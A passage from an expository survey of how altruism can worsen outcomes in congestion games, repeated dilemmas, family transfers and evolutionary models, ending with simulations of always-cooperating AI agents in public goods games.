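With only a few agents, each move is large, and even a group made up entirely of altruists can get stuck. For linear delays and agents who all have the same α, Caragiannis and co-authors found a price of anarchy of

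(5 + 4α)/(2 + α),

which is where the rise from 2.5 to 3 mentioned earlier comes from. Chen and colleagues show that the same limit holds for agents who learn through repeated play, as long as none of them would have done better in the long run by sticking to a single choice. They also give a three-player example that reaches the limit exactly.

In the example with α = 1, three drivers each have a home route made up of their own main road and side street. Each can instead take a detour over the other two drivers' main roads and one of their side streets, with no two detours using the same side street. A main road takes 2 minutes for every car on it, and a side street takes 1. If all three take their home routes, each trip takes 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If all three take their detours, every main road carries two cars, so each trip takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes, for a total of 27.

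A selfish driver would leave the detour, because her home route would take 8 minutes even with the others in the way. In fact the home route is faster for her whatever the others do, so three selfish drivers always end up with the total of 9. An altruist going home would also save herself 1 minute. But she would slow down the two drivers on her main road and the one on her side street, and they would lose more than they gained from the roads she left, by 1 minute in total. She has no reason to move. (If the main roads took 1.9 minutes per car instead of 2, moving would make the total strictly worse.)

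If all three went home together, they would save 18 minutes, and even two of them would save 6. A driver acting alone can't bring that about, so she counts the crowding she would cause on roads that the others shouldn't be using. As in the exam game, selfish agents never fall into this trap.

In *cost-sharing games*, agents split the cost of whatever they use, and altruism can keep them using something far more expensive than the alternative. Suppose ten households each pay £2,000 a year to share an old boiler that costs £20,000, when they could share a new one for £1,000. A household that switched alone would save £1,000, but its neighbours would have to pay £2,000 more between them for the old boiler. With α = 1/2, the household gives its neighbours' loss half the weight of its own gain, so the two cancel out and nobody switches. Selfish households would keep the old boiler only if it cost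 £10,000 or less. Chen and colleagues prove that for n agents the price of anarchy is n/(1 − α), which has no upper limit as α approaches 1. Full altruists would never leave the old boiler one at a time, because the first to switch would add the cost of the new boiler while the others still used the old one.

The best equilibrium gets better as altruism rises. In congestion games with linear delays, Chen and colleagues show that it costs at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum. They use a quantity that falls whenever an agent makes a move it prefers:

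(1 − α)Φ + αC.

Here C is the total cost, and Φ is a sum that falls whenever a selfish agent makes a move it prefers. The choices that minimize the whole expression must be an equilibrium, since any move an agent preferred would reduce it further. The expression lies between (1 + α)/2 times C and C, so the total cost of those choices can't be far above the optimum. At α = 1 the expression equals C, so the optimum is an equilibrium, as Regan's theorem also implies. For cost-sharing with ten agents, the corresponding limit falls from about 2.9 at α = 0 to 1 at α = 1.

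The worst equilibrium does not always get worse as altruism rises. Chen and colleagues prove that in one class of games about where to build facilities, the price of anarchy is 2 however altruistic the agents are. In *singleton games*, each agent uses only one resource, like a job that runs on a single server. If all agents have the same options and delays are linear, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1 as everyone's α rises from 0 to 1. It also falls as full altruists replace selfish agents one by one.

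These improvements disappear if agents choose at random. When ten jobs pick randomly among ten equal servers, the expected total delay is 19 instead of the ideal 10. Choosing this way is an equilibrium at every level of altruism, because no server looks better than another. Unequal access also causes trouble, as it did on Brown's three roads. Hoefer and Skopalik (2018), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, note that in singleton games with linear delays, full altruists can get stuck if some of them cannot use every resource.

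Hoefer and Skopalik also show that a mixed group may never reach an equilibrium. In their example, three selfish agents and one altruist each place one job on one of two servers. Each server has a delay of 4 with one job, 8 with two and 9 with three. When the jobs split two and two, the total delay is 32, and the altruist moves to reduce it to 31. A selfish agent on the server with three jobs then moves to the other to cut its own delay from 9 to 8. This restores the even split, and the altruist moves again. With linear delays, this cycle can't happen and an equilibrium always exists.

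### Coalitions

An agent can also care fully about some people and not at all about the rest. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler studied this case in *The Effect of Collusion in Congestion Games* (2006). Their agents form coalitions, each of which minimises the total cost of its own members. As Chen and colleagues recount, the resulting equilibria can be worse for society than those without coalitions. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler's measure is the *price of collusion*, which *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015) defines as the cost of the worst equilibrium with coalitions divided by the cost of the worst one without them.

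A coalition can even harm its own members. In the three-road example, suppose the long road takes 30 minutes and one firm owns the 1,000 driverless cars and cares only about its own fleet. The firm sends 500 of them along the long road so that the other 500 can go faster. Ordinary drivers fill the space, so the narrow road still takes 20 minutes and the fleet's average rises from 20 minutes to 25.

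### From worst cases to actual roads

These worst-case bounds don't show how common harm is on real roads, or how large it would be on a network that only partly resembles the worst one. The models also assume that the number of trips is fixed and that each road's delay depends only on its own traffic. In a city, people can leave earlier or stay at home, and queues spill back through junctions.

Yi and Wei work out conditions under which altruists help or harm on a given network. They test a Braess network with a direct road from origin to destination. With one set of delays, total travel time falls as the share of altruistic cars grows. With a slower direct road, it first rises, until about 5% of the cars are altruistic. But solving their equations gives a peak only about 0.09% above the all-selfish level.

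The equations also show why the total rises. In the model's units of time, the first altruists to take the direct road make their own trips 4.41 longer than they would be elsewhere. This would save the other drivers 4.89 in total if nobody else changed routes. But the selfish drivers do change routes, which cuts the saving by about a tenth, to 4.38. The result is a net loss of 0.03 instead of a net gain of 0.48.

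Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated traffic on the street networks of Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France. Human drivers first learned their routes over 300 simulated days. The researchers then replaced some of them with driverless cars, which learned by trial and error over 10,000 more days. Each driverless car tried to minimise its own travel time plus a weight times the delay it caused everyone else. That weight is α on the scale used here. The researchers measured the delay by rerunning each day without the car.

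In Ingolstadt, with 40% of the cars driverless, travel times changed as follows from their level before the switch:

| Weight on others' delay | Human drivers | Driverless cars | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
| 0.2 | about 1.0% longer | about 2.5% shorter | about 0.4% shorter |

An altruism weight of 0.1 helped both human drivers and driverless cars on average. Doubling it to 0.2 helped the humans slightly more but made things much worse for the driverless cars, and the overall gain fell to about its level with selfish cars. At 0.5 the overall result was worse still. Provins showed a similar pattern, with overall travel times worsening at a weight of 1. These differences are small, and the best weight is uncertain because the overall figures in Ingolstadt varied between repeated runs by about 0.4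 percentage points, as much as the gain from raising the weight to 0.1.

Brown's mechanism can't explain the harm at high weights, because Psarou and colleagues stopped the human drivers from learning once the driverless cars arrived, so no human could respond to the space an altruistic car left. With a weight of 1, the driverless cars in effect all had the same goal, to minimise total travel time, and they could have matched the selfish cars' result by copying their routes. They did worse, which suggests that they failed to find good routes together. They may have settled into a poor equilibrium like the three drivers on their detours, or the delays they caused to hundreds of other vehicles may have been too noisy a signal to learn from. The study does not show which explanation is right.

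## Theory of repeated dealings: weaker punishment and invited exploitation

Neighbours, relatives and business partners deal with each other repeatedly, so each can respond to how the other behaved before. This gives even selfish people a reason to cooperate, because anyone they cheat may stop cooperating with them. Concern for others makes people less tempted to cheat, but it can also make them less willing to punish cheats and more open to exploitation by people who expect them to be kind.

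### How a threat sustains cooperation

Suppose two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, with no fixed last round. Both follow *grim trigger*, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Whether this keeps them cooperating depends on how much they care about the future. The *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is near 1 for a patient agent and lower if the agents may never meet again.

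A selfish agent who defects gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, and 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Discounted by δ per round, the later losses of 1 add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). This total is at least as large as the one-time gain of 1 when δ is 0.5 or more, so selfish agents with that much patience can cooperate indefinitely.

Now give both agents an altruism weight of 0.2. They value mutual cooperation at 3.6, defecting against a cooperator at 4 and mutual defection at 2.4. The gain from defecting shrinks from 1 to 0.4, because the agent minds what its partner loses. The loss in each later round grows from 1 to 1.2, because the agent also minds that its partner no longer gets the benefits of cooperation. A discount factor of 0.25 is now enough. Alger and Weibull give the general formula for the lowest discount factor that works:

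δ = [T − R − α(R − S)] / [T − P − α(P − S)].

With these payoffs, the lowest δ at which grim trigger sustains cooperation is (1 − 3α)/(2 − 2α). This falls from 0.5 at α = 0 to zero at α = 1/3, where the agents would cooperate even in a single encounter. Altruism helps here. If δ is 0.3, two selfish agents using grim trigger can't sustain cooperation and get 2 each per round, while two agents with α = 0.2 can get 3 each.

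The formula takes for granted that the agents would carry out their threat. Someone who has promised to defect forever must actually prefer defecting when the time comes. Against a defector, cooperating costs an agent P − S and brings the other T − P, so an altruist prefers to defect only as long as α is at most

(P − S)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, this limit is 1, so the threat is credible at every level of altruism. In other games the limit can be lower than (T − R)/(R − S), the threshold for cooperating in a single encounter.

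Alger and Weibull give an example with T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. Cooperating with a defector lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 8, so agents with α above 1/4 would rather cooperate than go on defecting. But they still prefer to exploit a cooperator until α reaches 2/3, because doing so raises their own payoff by 4 and lowers the other's by 6. As α rises from 0 to 1/4, the discount factor that grim trigger requires falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, grim trigger fails however patient the agents are, because neither believes that the other would defect forever. Alger and Weibull conclude that cooperation is unsustainable in this range.

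That conclusion depends on the choice of punishment. A result in game theory, the *folk theorem*, implies that sufficiently patient players can almost always sustain an outcome that is better for each of them than the worst the others can force on them. Altruists in this game can do so with a different punishment, in which the offender cooperates forever after a breach while the victim defects. At α = 1/2, both would carry this out. The offender values cooperating with a defector at 5 and defecting too at 3, and the victim values exploiting the offender at 10 and cooperating at 9. The breach gains the offender 1, and the punishment then lowers its payoff by 4 per round, from the 9 it gets under mutual cooperation to 5. A discount factor of 0.2 is therefore enough, compared with 0.5 for selfish agents. Alger and Weibull analyze only grim trigger, so they don't consider this punishment. Altruism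 makes cooperation easier in this game too, provided that the agents choose a threat they are willing to carry out.

### Altruists who go on sharing after a breach

For an example in which altruists need more patience than selfish agents, we can turn to Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*. Two people each receive one unit of their own good in every period, say bread for one and cheese for the other. Each decides how much to keep and gives the rest to the other. If x is the share a person keeps and y is the share the partner keeps, the person's material payoff is

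[x(1 − y)]^(1/4).

Both want some of each good, so the best equal arrangement is for each to keep half, which gives each a payoff of about 0.71. Without a threat, selfish people keep as much as the rules allow, 99%, and each gets about 0.32. Altruists keep a share of 1/(1 + α).

Suppose that a breach of equal sharing sends both people back permanently to what they would do without a threat. Putting these payoffs into Alger and Weibull's version of the model gives the following figures:

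| Altruism weight α | Share each keeps after a breach | Payoff after a breach | Discount factor needed for equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 1/9 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 1/4 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 0.69 | 0.39 |

Alger and Weibull put the increase between the first two rows at 40%, but their formula gives about a third. As α approaches 1, the discount factor needed approaches 0.4. When α is exactly 1, neither partner gains from a breach, so the pair need no patience. Altruism also helps slightly when α is below about 0.01, because such weak altruists still keep 99% after a breach.

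In the prisoner's dilemma, agents either cooperate or defect, and mutual defection gives each a payoff of 2 however much they care about each other. In the sharing game, people can give a little or a lot, and altruists keep giving something after cooperation breaks down. A breakdown therefore hurts them less, which makes the threat of one weaker. At α = 1/9, their temptation to cheat is about a third smaller than selfish people's, but their loss from a breakdown is less than half as large, so the weaker threat outweighs the smaller temptation.

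Altruists need more patience to share equally, but falling slightly short of equal sharing lowers their payoff very little. With a discount factor of 0.3, selfish partners can sustain equal sharing and get 0.71 each. Partners with α = 1/9 can't, and they get 0.55 each if their arrangement breaks down completely. But by the same kind of calculation, they can sustain an agreement in which each keeps 55%, and their payoff is then only about a quarter of one per cent below that of the selfish pair.

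A moral disposition does not solve this problem. Alger and Weibull find that *Homo moralis*, who asks what would happen if others acted the same way, needs even more patience in this game than an altruist with an equally strong concern. Moralists also keep sharing after a breach.

### Better punishments

Bernheim and Stark observed that people may see an altruist as a "softy" and not take the altruist's threats seriously. The only threat they studied was a return to what people would do anyway. In *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, Povey (2012) asks what happens when a society uses the most effective punishments available.

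He imagines people on a desert island, each sitting in a garden with a bottle of beer. One at a time, they finish their beer and decide whether to walk to the bin or throw the bottle into someone else's garden. A thrown bottle lowers the garden owner's payoff by 1. Walking lowers the walker's payoff by between 0 and 1, depending on the distance to the bin, so walking is always better for the group. To deter throwing, the islanders can threaten to throw all later bottles into the garden of anyone who throws one.

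Povey distinguishes three effects of altruism. Altruists are less tempted to throw a bottle in the first place (the *temptation effect*) and less willing to punish an offender by throwing one (the *willingness effect*). An altruistic offender also minds the punishment less, because each bottle that lands in the garden has saved someone else a walk (the *severity effect*).

Suppose first that people punish only when it suits them, so that an altruist throws a bottle at an offender only if the effort of the walk exceeds α. If all distances are equally likely, the islanders must be patient enough to have a discount factor of at least 0.5 when α = 0, about 0.62 when α = 0.5 and about 0.87 when α = 0.9 to keep the island free of litter. In this case altruism always makes that harder, because the punishment weakens faster than the temptation to litter.

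The islanders can do better by also punishing anyone who fails to punish. An altruist may then throw a bottle at an offender even when the bin is close, for fear of becoming the next target. *The Limits to Altruism* (Povey, 2018) finds that, in this case, an altruism weight of about 0.42 keeps the island clean over the widest range of discount factors. The islanders then need a discount factor of only about 0.42, compared with 0.5 if they are selfish. Beyond that weight, altruism makes people too reluctant to punish, and Povey proves that for any discount factor below 1, a level of altruism close enough to 1 makes a perfectly clean island impossible.

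His conclusion that too much altruism is bad for society rests on a demanding standard, a perfectly clean island. Even if all punishment stopped, people with α = 0.9 would throw a bottle only when the inconvenience of the walk exceeded 0.9. The average loss would be 0.005 per turn, compared with 0.5 among selfish people without punishment. Bernheim and Stark similarly proved that in repeated games the outcome approaches the best possible as altruism approaches 1. Intermediate levels of altruism are more worrying, because people may care enough to spare an offender but not enough to behave well without a threat.

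### Kindness lowers the standard

Punishment is possible even when a game is played only once. In the public goods game in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012), group members see what everyone contributed and can then punish each other, though doing so lowers their own payoff. The punishment could be criticism, shunning or violence. Members punish free riders out of anger, not to improve their future behaviour.

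Each member contributes an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs the member e²/2. Every unit of effort brings φ to each person in the group, including the contributor. The value a member places on another's payoff depends on that person's contribution:

a + λ(2e − 1).

Here a is unconditional altruism, and λ is the strength of *reciprocity*, the tendency to wish good contributors well and free riders ill. Someone who contributes everything gets a weight of a + λ, and someone who contributes nothing gets a − λ. (Hwang and Bowles apply these weights to the average of the other members' payoffs. In a group of n people, a therefore corresponds to an altruism weight α of a/(n − 1) towards each person.)

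Members punish anyone whose payoff they value negatively. Setting the expression to zero gives the contribution that just avoids punishment:

e = (λ − a)/(2λ).

With λ = 0.8, this is 0.5 when a = 0 but only 0.25 when a = 0.4. More altruistic members are slower to anger, so people can contribute less without being punished. If φ is at most 0.25, they contribute exactly enough to avoid punishment, because they don't think contributing more is worth it.

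For example, in a group of ten with φ = 0.2, raising a from 0 to 0.4 halves contributions and reduces each person's material payoff from about 0.88 to 0.47. Nobody punishes anyone in either case, so the group has no savings on punishment to offset the loss.

When reciprocity is weaker, contributions can rise with altruism, then fall and then rise again. With λ = 0.1 and φ = 0.2, Hwang and Bowles's formulas give these contributions:

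| Altruism a | Contribution | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.396 | members accept some punishment |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | members just avoid punishment |
| 0.04 | 0.30 | members just avoid punishment |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | members just avoid punishment |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | members give more than they need to |
| close to 1 | 0.40 | members give more than they need to |

When a is below 0.02, members contribute too little to avoid all punishment. Altruism makes each punishment milder, but it doesn't change how much punishment a member avoids by contributing a little more. Because altruism also gives members a second reason to contribute, contributions rise slightly.

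When altruism is between 0.02 and 0.06, members contribute just enough to avoid punishment. As altruism rises within this range, the group tolerates lower contributions, and members give less because their concern for the others isn't yet strong enough to make them give more than they have to.

Above a = 0.06, more altruism raises contributions, because punishment no longer affects anyone's choice and there is no threat left to weaken. But contributions recover slowly, and even when a is close to 1 they barely return to their level at a = 0.02. With λ = 0.8, there is no range in which members accept punishment. Contributions start at 0.5 when a = 0, fall to 0.2 when a = 0.48, and then climb to only about 0.35. Hwang and Bowles prove in general that stronger reciprocity widens the range in which altruism does harm.

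The lowest contribution in both examples, 0.2, equals φ, the amount selfish people would contribute if nobody could punish them. At that level, members' altruism and their resentment of low contributors cancel out, so they act as if they did not care about each other. Altruism therefore makes the group worse off than a group of reciprocators without altruism, but it doesn't reduce contributions below those of an entirely selfish group.

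The result also depends on why people punish. Hwang and Bowles point out that altruists might be angrier at free riders because they feel for the people whom free riding hurts, and this could make up for their reluctance to harm anyone. If members rewarded high contributors instead of punishing low ones, more altruism could not reduce contributions. The problem also would not arise in the same way if some members were altruists and others were reciprocators, because the altruists would not weaken the reciprocators' anger.

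Even when some members are selfish, more altruism among altruistic reciprocators can lower contributions under some conditions if the group is large and reciprocators make up more than a quarter of it. The range of these conditions widens as their share grows. Measuring how much real altruists punish requires laboratory experiments. In evolutionary models, unconditional cooperators can also displace punishers from a population.

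### The Samaritan's dilemma

Someone who can't bring himself to punish others may also be unable to refuse them help. In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described the *Samaritan's dilemma*, in which a generous person's willingness to help gives others a reason to need it. Lindbeck and Weibull's siblings each play both roles, saving too little because they count on each other for help.

Tom has £120,000 to spread over his working life and his retirement. His sister Ruth will have £120,000 of her own when he retires. There is no interest. Tom's material payoff is the sum of the logarithms of what he spends in each period, and Ruth's is the logarithm of what she spends, so an extra pound matters more to someone who has little. Social welfare is the sum of all three logarithms, which is higher when the product of the three amounts is higher.

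If Ruth is selfish, Tom saves half his money and spends £60,000 in each period. If she instead has an altruism weight of 1/2, she gives him money once he has retired, until he has half as much as she does. If he has saved £60,000, he already has half as much, and she gives him nothing. If he has saved less, each pound he saved reduces her gift by about 67p, so it leaves him only about 33p better off in retirement. He does best to save nothing, spend £120,000 while he is working and let Ruth give him £40,000 later.

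| (thousands of pounds) | Tom, working | Tom, retired | Ruth | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is selfish | 60 | 60 | 120 | 432,000 |
| Ruth is altruistic | 120 | 40 | 80 | 384,000 |
| Ruth is altruistic and must give Tom 20 | 70 | 70 | 100 | 490,000 |

Ruth's altruism lowers social welfare. It makes Tom better off and Ruth worse off, even counting the satisfaction she takes in his payoff. The total amount of money is the same in every row. Welfare falls because Tom spends lavishly while working and then has little in retirement. He would not spend this way if he had to pay for it himself.

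Ruth could avoid this if she could convince Tom in advance that she would not help, but he knows she won't be able to watch him struggle. An altruist in her position may try to avoid exploitation in wasteful ways. Povey describes a game from Bernheim and Stark's paper in which the altruist spends first, the selfish person spends next, and the altruist then gives away part of what is left. The altruist spends too much at the start to have less to give later. This discourages the selfish person from overspending, but the altruist would have preferred to spread the spending more evenly.

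The last row of the table shows a better remedy, a law that makes Ruth pay £20,000 towards Tom's retirement whatever he does. He now does best to save £50,000, so that he has £70,000 in each period. If he saved nothing, Ruth would still top up the payment, but only until he had £40,000, as before. For Tom, £70,000 in both periods is slightly better than £120,000 followed by £40,000. The law doesn't forbid Ruth to help, and it leaves both of them better off than her voluntary gift did.

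Glazer and Kondo (2010), in *Governmental Transfers Can Reduce a Moral Hazard Problem*, study a donor with two selfish relatives. Each relative knows that the donor will take money from the thriftier one and give it to the other. If the donor is altruistic enough and the relatives care little enough about the future, both save very little or even go into debt. Glazer and Kondo prove that a compulsory transfer smaller than the donor's voluntary gifts can then lead both relatives to save more and leave all three people better off. The government can't move the payment from a thrifty relative to a spendthrift one, so neither gains by looking poor. Glazer and Kondo see this as an argument for social security.

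### The rotten kid theorem

Gary Becker, another economist, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. According to his *rotten kid theorem*, even a completely selfish child will act to maximize the family's income if a sufficiently altruistic parent gives the child money afterwards.

Suppose a mother has £100,000 and her grown-up son has £20,000. He could make another £10,000 in a way that would cost her £30,000. If she were selfish, he would do it, and the family's total would fall from £120,000 to £100,000. But suppose she is as altruistic as Ruth and will give him money until he has half as much as she does. He then always ends up with a third of the family's total. He gets £40,000 if he leaves her money alone and only about £33,000 if he doesn't, so he leaves it alone. Her generosity makes a selfish person act as if he cared about the family.

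This works only if the mother gives last. If she hands over £20,000 at the start, the son can expect nothing more from her, so he takes the extra £10,000 and each of them ends up with £50,000. Becker did not discuss the order of moves. *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) recounts that Jack Hirshleifer pointed out its importance, citing King Lear, who gave his daughters everything and then found himself at their mercy.

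Ruth has the opposite problem. She gets the outcome she most wants if she fixes her gift before Tom decides how much to save, and suffers if she decides afterwards. So neither order of moves is always better for an altruist. Dijkstra works out the conditions for each case.

Moving first gives the altruist the best outcome by her own standards only if, on balance, the selfish person's choice affects nobody else's payoff. Once Ruth has fixed her gift, Tom bears all the consequences of saving too little, so he saves the right amount. The son's choice, however, takes money from his mother, and a gift she has already made gives him no reason to consider her loss.

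Moving last works only if the selfish person can't change the *price* of his own payoff, meaning how much the altruist has to give up to raise it by one unit. The son can't change it, because only money is at stake and a pound from his mother is always worth a pound to him. Tom can, because a pound does more for him when he is poor. Once he has spent his savings, each pound from Ruth helps him more, so she gives more. If Tom's early spending also cost Ruth money directly, neither order of moves would give her the outcome she most wants.

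Dijkstra notes that a government that cares about its citizens' welfare can be in the altruist's position too. If homeowners expect the government to compensate anyone without flood insurance, they have less reason to buy it, just as Tom has less reason to save. The government would do better to decide before a flood how much it will pay, and to pay the insured and the uninsured the same amount. It would also have to keep to that decision after the flood, when some of the uninsured had lost their homes.

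## Evolutionary models: unconditional cooperators and the return of defectors

Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain animal behaviour, models populations whose members follow fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, and need not reason about each other. Each member collects payoffs from the others it meets. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, either because their users leave more offspring or because others copy them. Occasionally a member adopts a strategy at random, which modellers call a *mutation*.

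Under one common copying rule, a member compares its payoff with that of someone picked at random, and switches to that person's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βD)),

where D is how much more the other person earned and β is the *intensity of selection*. If the other person earned 1 more, the chance of switching is about 52% when β = 0.1, 73% when β = 1 and 99% when β = 5. At a low β, people copy each other almost at random.

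### From defection to cooperation and back

*Tit for tat* is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It became famous by winning a computer tournament, but García and Traulsen point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) that it can't win any single contest, because it never defects more often than its opponent. The table shows what each strategy earns against each partner over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0.

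| | Against a defector | Against tit for tat | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 20 | 22 | 40 |
| **Tit for tat** | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In a population of defectors, everyone earns 20 per partner. A lone tit-for-tat player earns 18, because each partner exploits it once, so it can't spread in an infinitely large population, as *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* notes. But if tit-for-tat players make up more than a fifth of the population, they meet each other often enough to earn more than the defectors. At 30%, they average 21.6 per partner and the defectors average 20.6. In a finite population, chance can raise their share above a fifth.

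When everyone plays tit for tat, everyone cooperates and earns 30. An unconditional cooperator who joins them also earns 30, so selection neither favours nor opposes unconditional cooperators. Their number rises and falls by chance, which biologists call *neutral drift*.

A defector earns 22 against a tit-for-tat player and 40 against an unconditional cooperator, while players who cooperate with each other earn 30. Defectors therefore can't spread among tit-for-tat players alone, but they average more than 30 when unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population, and 32.8 at 60%. As defectors spread, unconditional cooperators decline fastest because they earn nothing against them. If more than a fifth of the remaining players still use tit for tat, they can spread again and replace the defectors. Otherwise everyone ends up defecting and earning 20, a third less than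 before.

The unconditional cooperators harm the group by replacing players who would have made defection unprofitable. They never take anything from anyone, and everyone earns 30 as long as the only other players are reciprocators.

### How long defection lasts

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied this cycle in finite populations. In their model, universal defection was the only *strict* Nash equilibrium, meaning the only state in which anyone who changed strategy alone would earn less. Classical theory, which assumes an infinite population, would therefore predict defection. The finite population cycled from defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, but it could spend almost all its time playing tit for tat.

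A small calculation shows how this can happen. It assumes 100 players who use the copying rule above with β = 1, applied to their average payoff per round, and mutations so rare that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) showed that the players in such a population all use the same strategy nearly all the time, so the calculation requires only the probability that a single mutant takes over.

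| | Ten rounds | A hundred rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that tit for tat takes over from defectors | 0.5% | 6% |
| Chance that unconditional cooperation takes over from tit for tat | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that defection takes over from unconditional cooperators | 65% | 65% |
| Share of time spent defecting | 66% | 13% |
| Share of time spent playing tit for tat | 33% | 85% |

Defectors soon replace unconditional cooperators, but these cooperators rarely take over in the first place because they have no advantage over tit for tat. The population recovers from defection faster when games are longer, because being exploited once then barely lowers tit for tat's total score. Tit for tat needs only four players to start winning in games of a hundred rounds, compared with 22 in games of ten.

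If nobody could play "always cooperate", both populations would play tit for tat practically all the time and earn an average of about 3 per round. With that strategy available, the average falls to about 2.9 in the long game and 2.3 in the short one. Unconditional cooperators therefore make both populations worse off, but the loss is small when players interact for long enough.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

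Tit for tat does poorly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads both to defect. In a very long game with rare mistakes, they average only 2.25 per round, the mean of the four payoffs. An unconditional cooperator doesn't retaliate, so it averages almost 3 with a tit-for-tat partner. Unconditional cooperators then spread because they score higher, rather than by luck.

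Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, worked out the consequences for large populations with rare mutations. When the only strategies are "always defect" and tit for tat, the population settles on tit for tat. When "always cooperate" is also available, the population spends virtually all its time defecting. Unconditional cooperators can replace tit for tat, and defectors can replace unconditional cooperators, in a population of any size. But tit for tat can replace defectors only if it first becomes common enough by luck, which becomes exponentially less likely as the population grows.

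The strategy *win-stay, lose-shift* resists this. It repeats its last move if it earned one of the two higher payoffs (T or R) and switches if it earned one of the two lower ones (P or S). After a mistake, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperation. If one of them defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it earns T and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn less in such a population than its members earn from each other, so they can't drift in.

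Imhof and his co-authors used the *donation game* to find when this works. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. Against defectors and unconditional cooperators, win-stay, lose-shift prevails if b is more than three times c and payoffs influence reproduction only weakly. When payoffs influence reproduction more strongly, the required ratio of b to c rises to about 3.6. If tit for tat is also available, a ratio of 2 is enough, because tit for tat displaces the defectors and win-stay, lose-shift then replaces tit for tat.

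They also tried *generous tit for tat*, which forgives some defections. The table shows the share of time that a population of 10,000 spends defecting when the cost is 1 and the other four strategies are available.

| Share of defections that generous tit for tat forgives | Benefit 1.5 | Benefit 2 | Benefit 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy not available | 97% | 92% | 3% |
| one in ten | 36% | 30% | 3% |
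| one in three | 95% | 46% | 2% |
| one in two | 98% | 89% | 2% |

When cooperation brings only modest benefits, forgiveness helps a great deal in small amounts but hardly at all in large ones. At a benefit of 2.5, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy dominates whether or not anyone is generous.

In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found a related cycle among strategies that vary in how toughly they respond to a partner. Extortioners keep the larger share but make unconditional cooperation their partner's best response. They help to move a large population from selfishness to compliance, after which other strategies can undermine the compliant ones.

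### Contributors who leave the punishing to others

Unconditional cooperators can also displace people who punish free riders. In the public goods game with four people and ten tokens each, suppose anyone can spend one token to take four from a free rider. If three people contribute and one doesn't, the free rider has 25 tokens and the others have 15 each. If all three punish him, he is left with 13. If only one does, he keeps 21, more than the 20 he would get by contributing.

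A contributor who punishes ends up with 14 tokens, while one who leaves punishment to others keeps 15. Economists call this *second-order free riding*, because such people contribute to the public good but not to punishing free riders. Once no free riders are left, both kinds of contributor earn the same, and the number of punishers can drift down until free riding pays again. The contributors who don't punish need not be kinder than the punishers, as Hwang and Bowles's altruists were, because their advantage comes from saving the cost of punishing.

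Punishment can survive second-order free riding. García and Traulsen describe a model in which people can stay out of the public goods game and receive a small fixed income instead. Defectors prevail if the game is compulsory, but if it is optional, people leave groups full of defectors, which gives contributors and punishers a chance to start again. The population still cycles between strategies, but punishers are the most common type in the long run.

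This result, too, depends on which strategies the modellers allow. The original model had four: contributing without punishing, contributing and punishing defectors, defecting, and staying out. If everyone can punish everyone, there are 24 strategies, including defectors who punish contributors, and cooperation collapses. If those who stay out can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain and the optimistic result returns, at least when selection is strong. García and Traulsen use the example of a group that hunts for food. People who stay at home can't see who shirked, so it makes sense that they can't punish, but whether the model should let the hunters punish them depends on the case.

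### Machines that always cooperate

In the models so far, unconditional cooperators can disappear when they earn too little. An AI system need not disappear this way, because its maker can program it to keep cooperating whatever it earns. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of work on mixed human and AI populations, such fixed cooperators can stabilise cooperation among fairly selfish people.

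Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, got a less encouraging result. In their simulation, a player and four neighbours play a public goods game in which each can contribute 1 and the pot is multiplied by r. Some of the neighbours are AI agents that follow one of three policies: they always contribute, they contribute as often as the player decides, or they mimic the player.

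Suppose r is 3, two neighbours are AI agents and the other two are people who give nothing. The player then earns the following:

| | If the player contributes | If the player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents, four people who give nothing | −0.4 | 0 |
| Two AI agents that always contribute | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Two AI agents that mimic the player | 0.8 | 0 |

Agents that always contribute make the player richer but leave the gain from free riding at 0.4. If players control the agents, a player does best by making them contribute while personally giving nothing. Only mimicking agents change the player's incentive, because contributing then brings in two other contributions.

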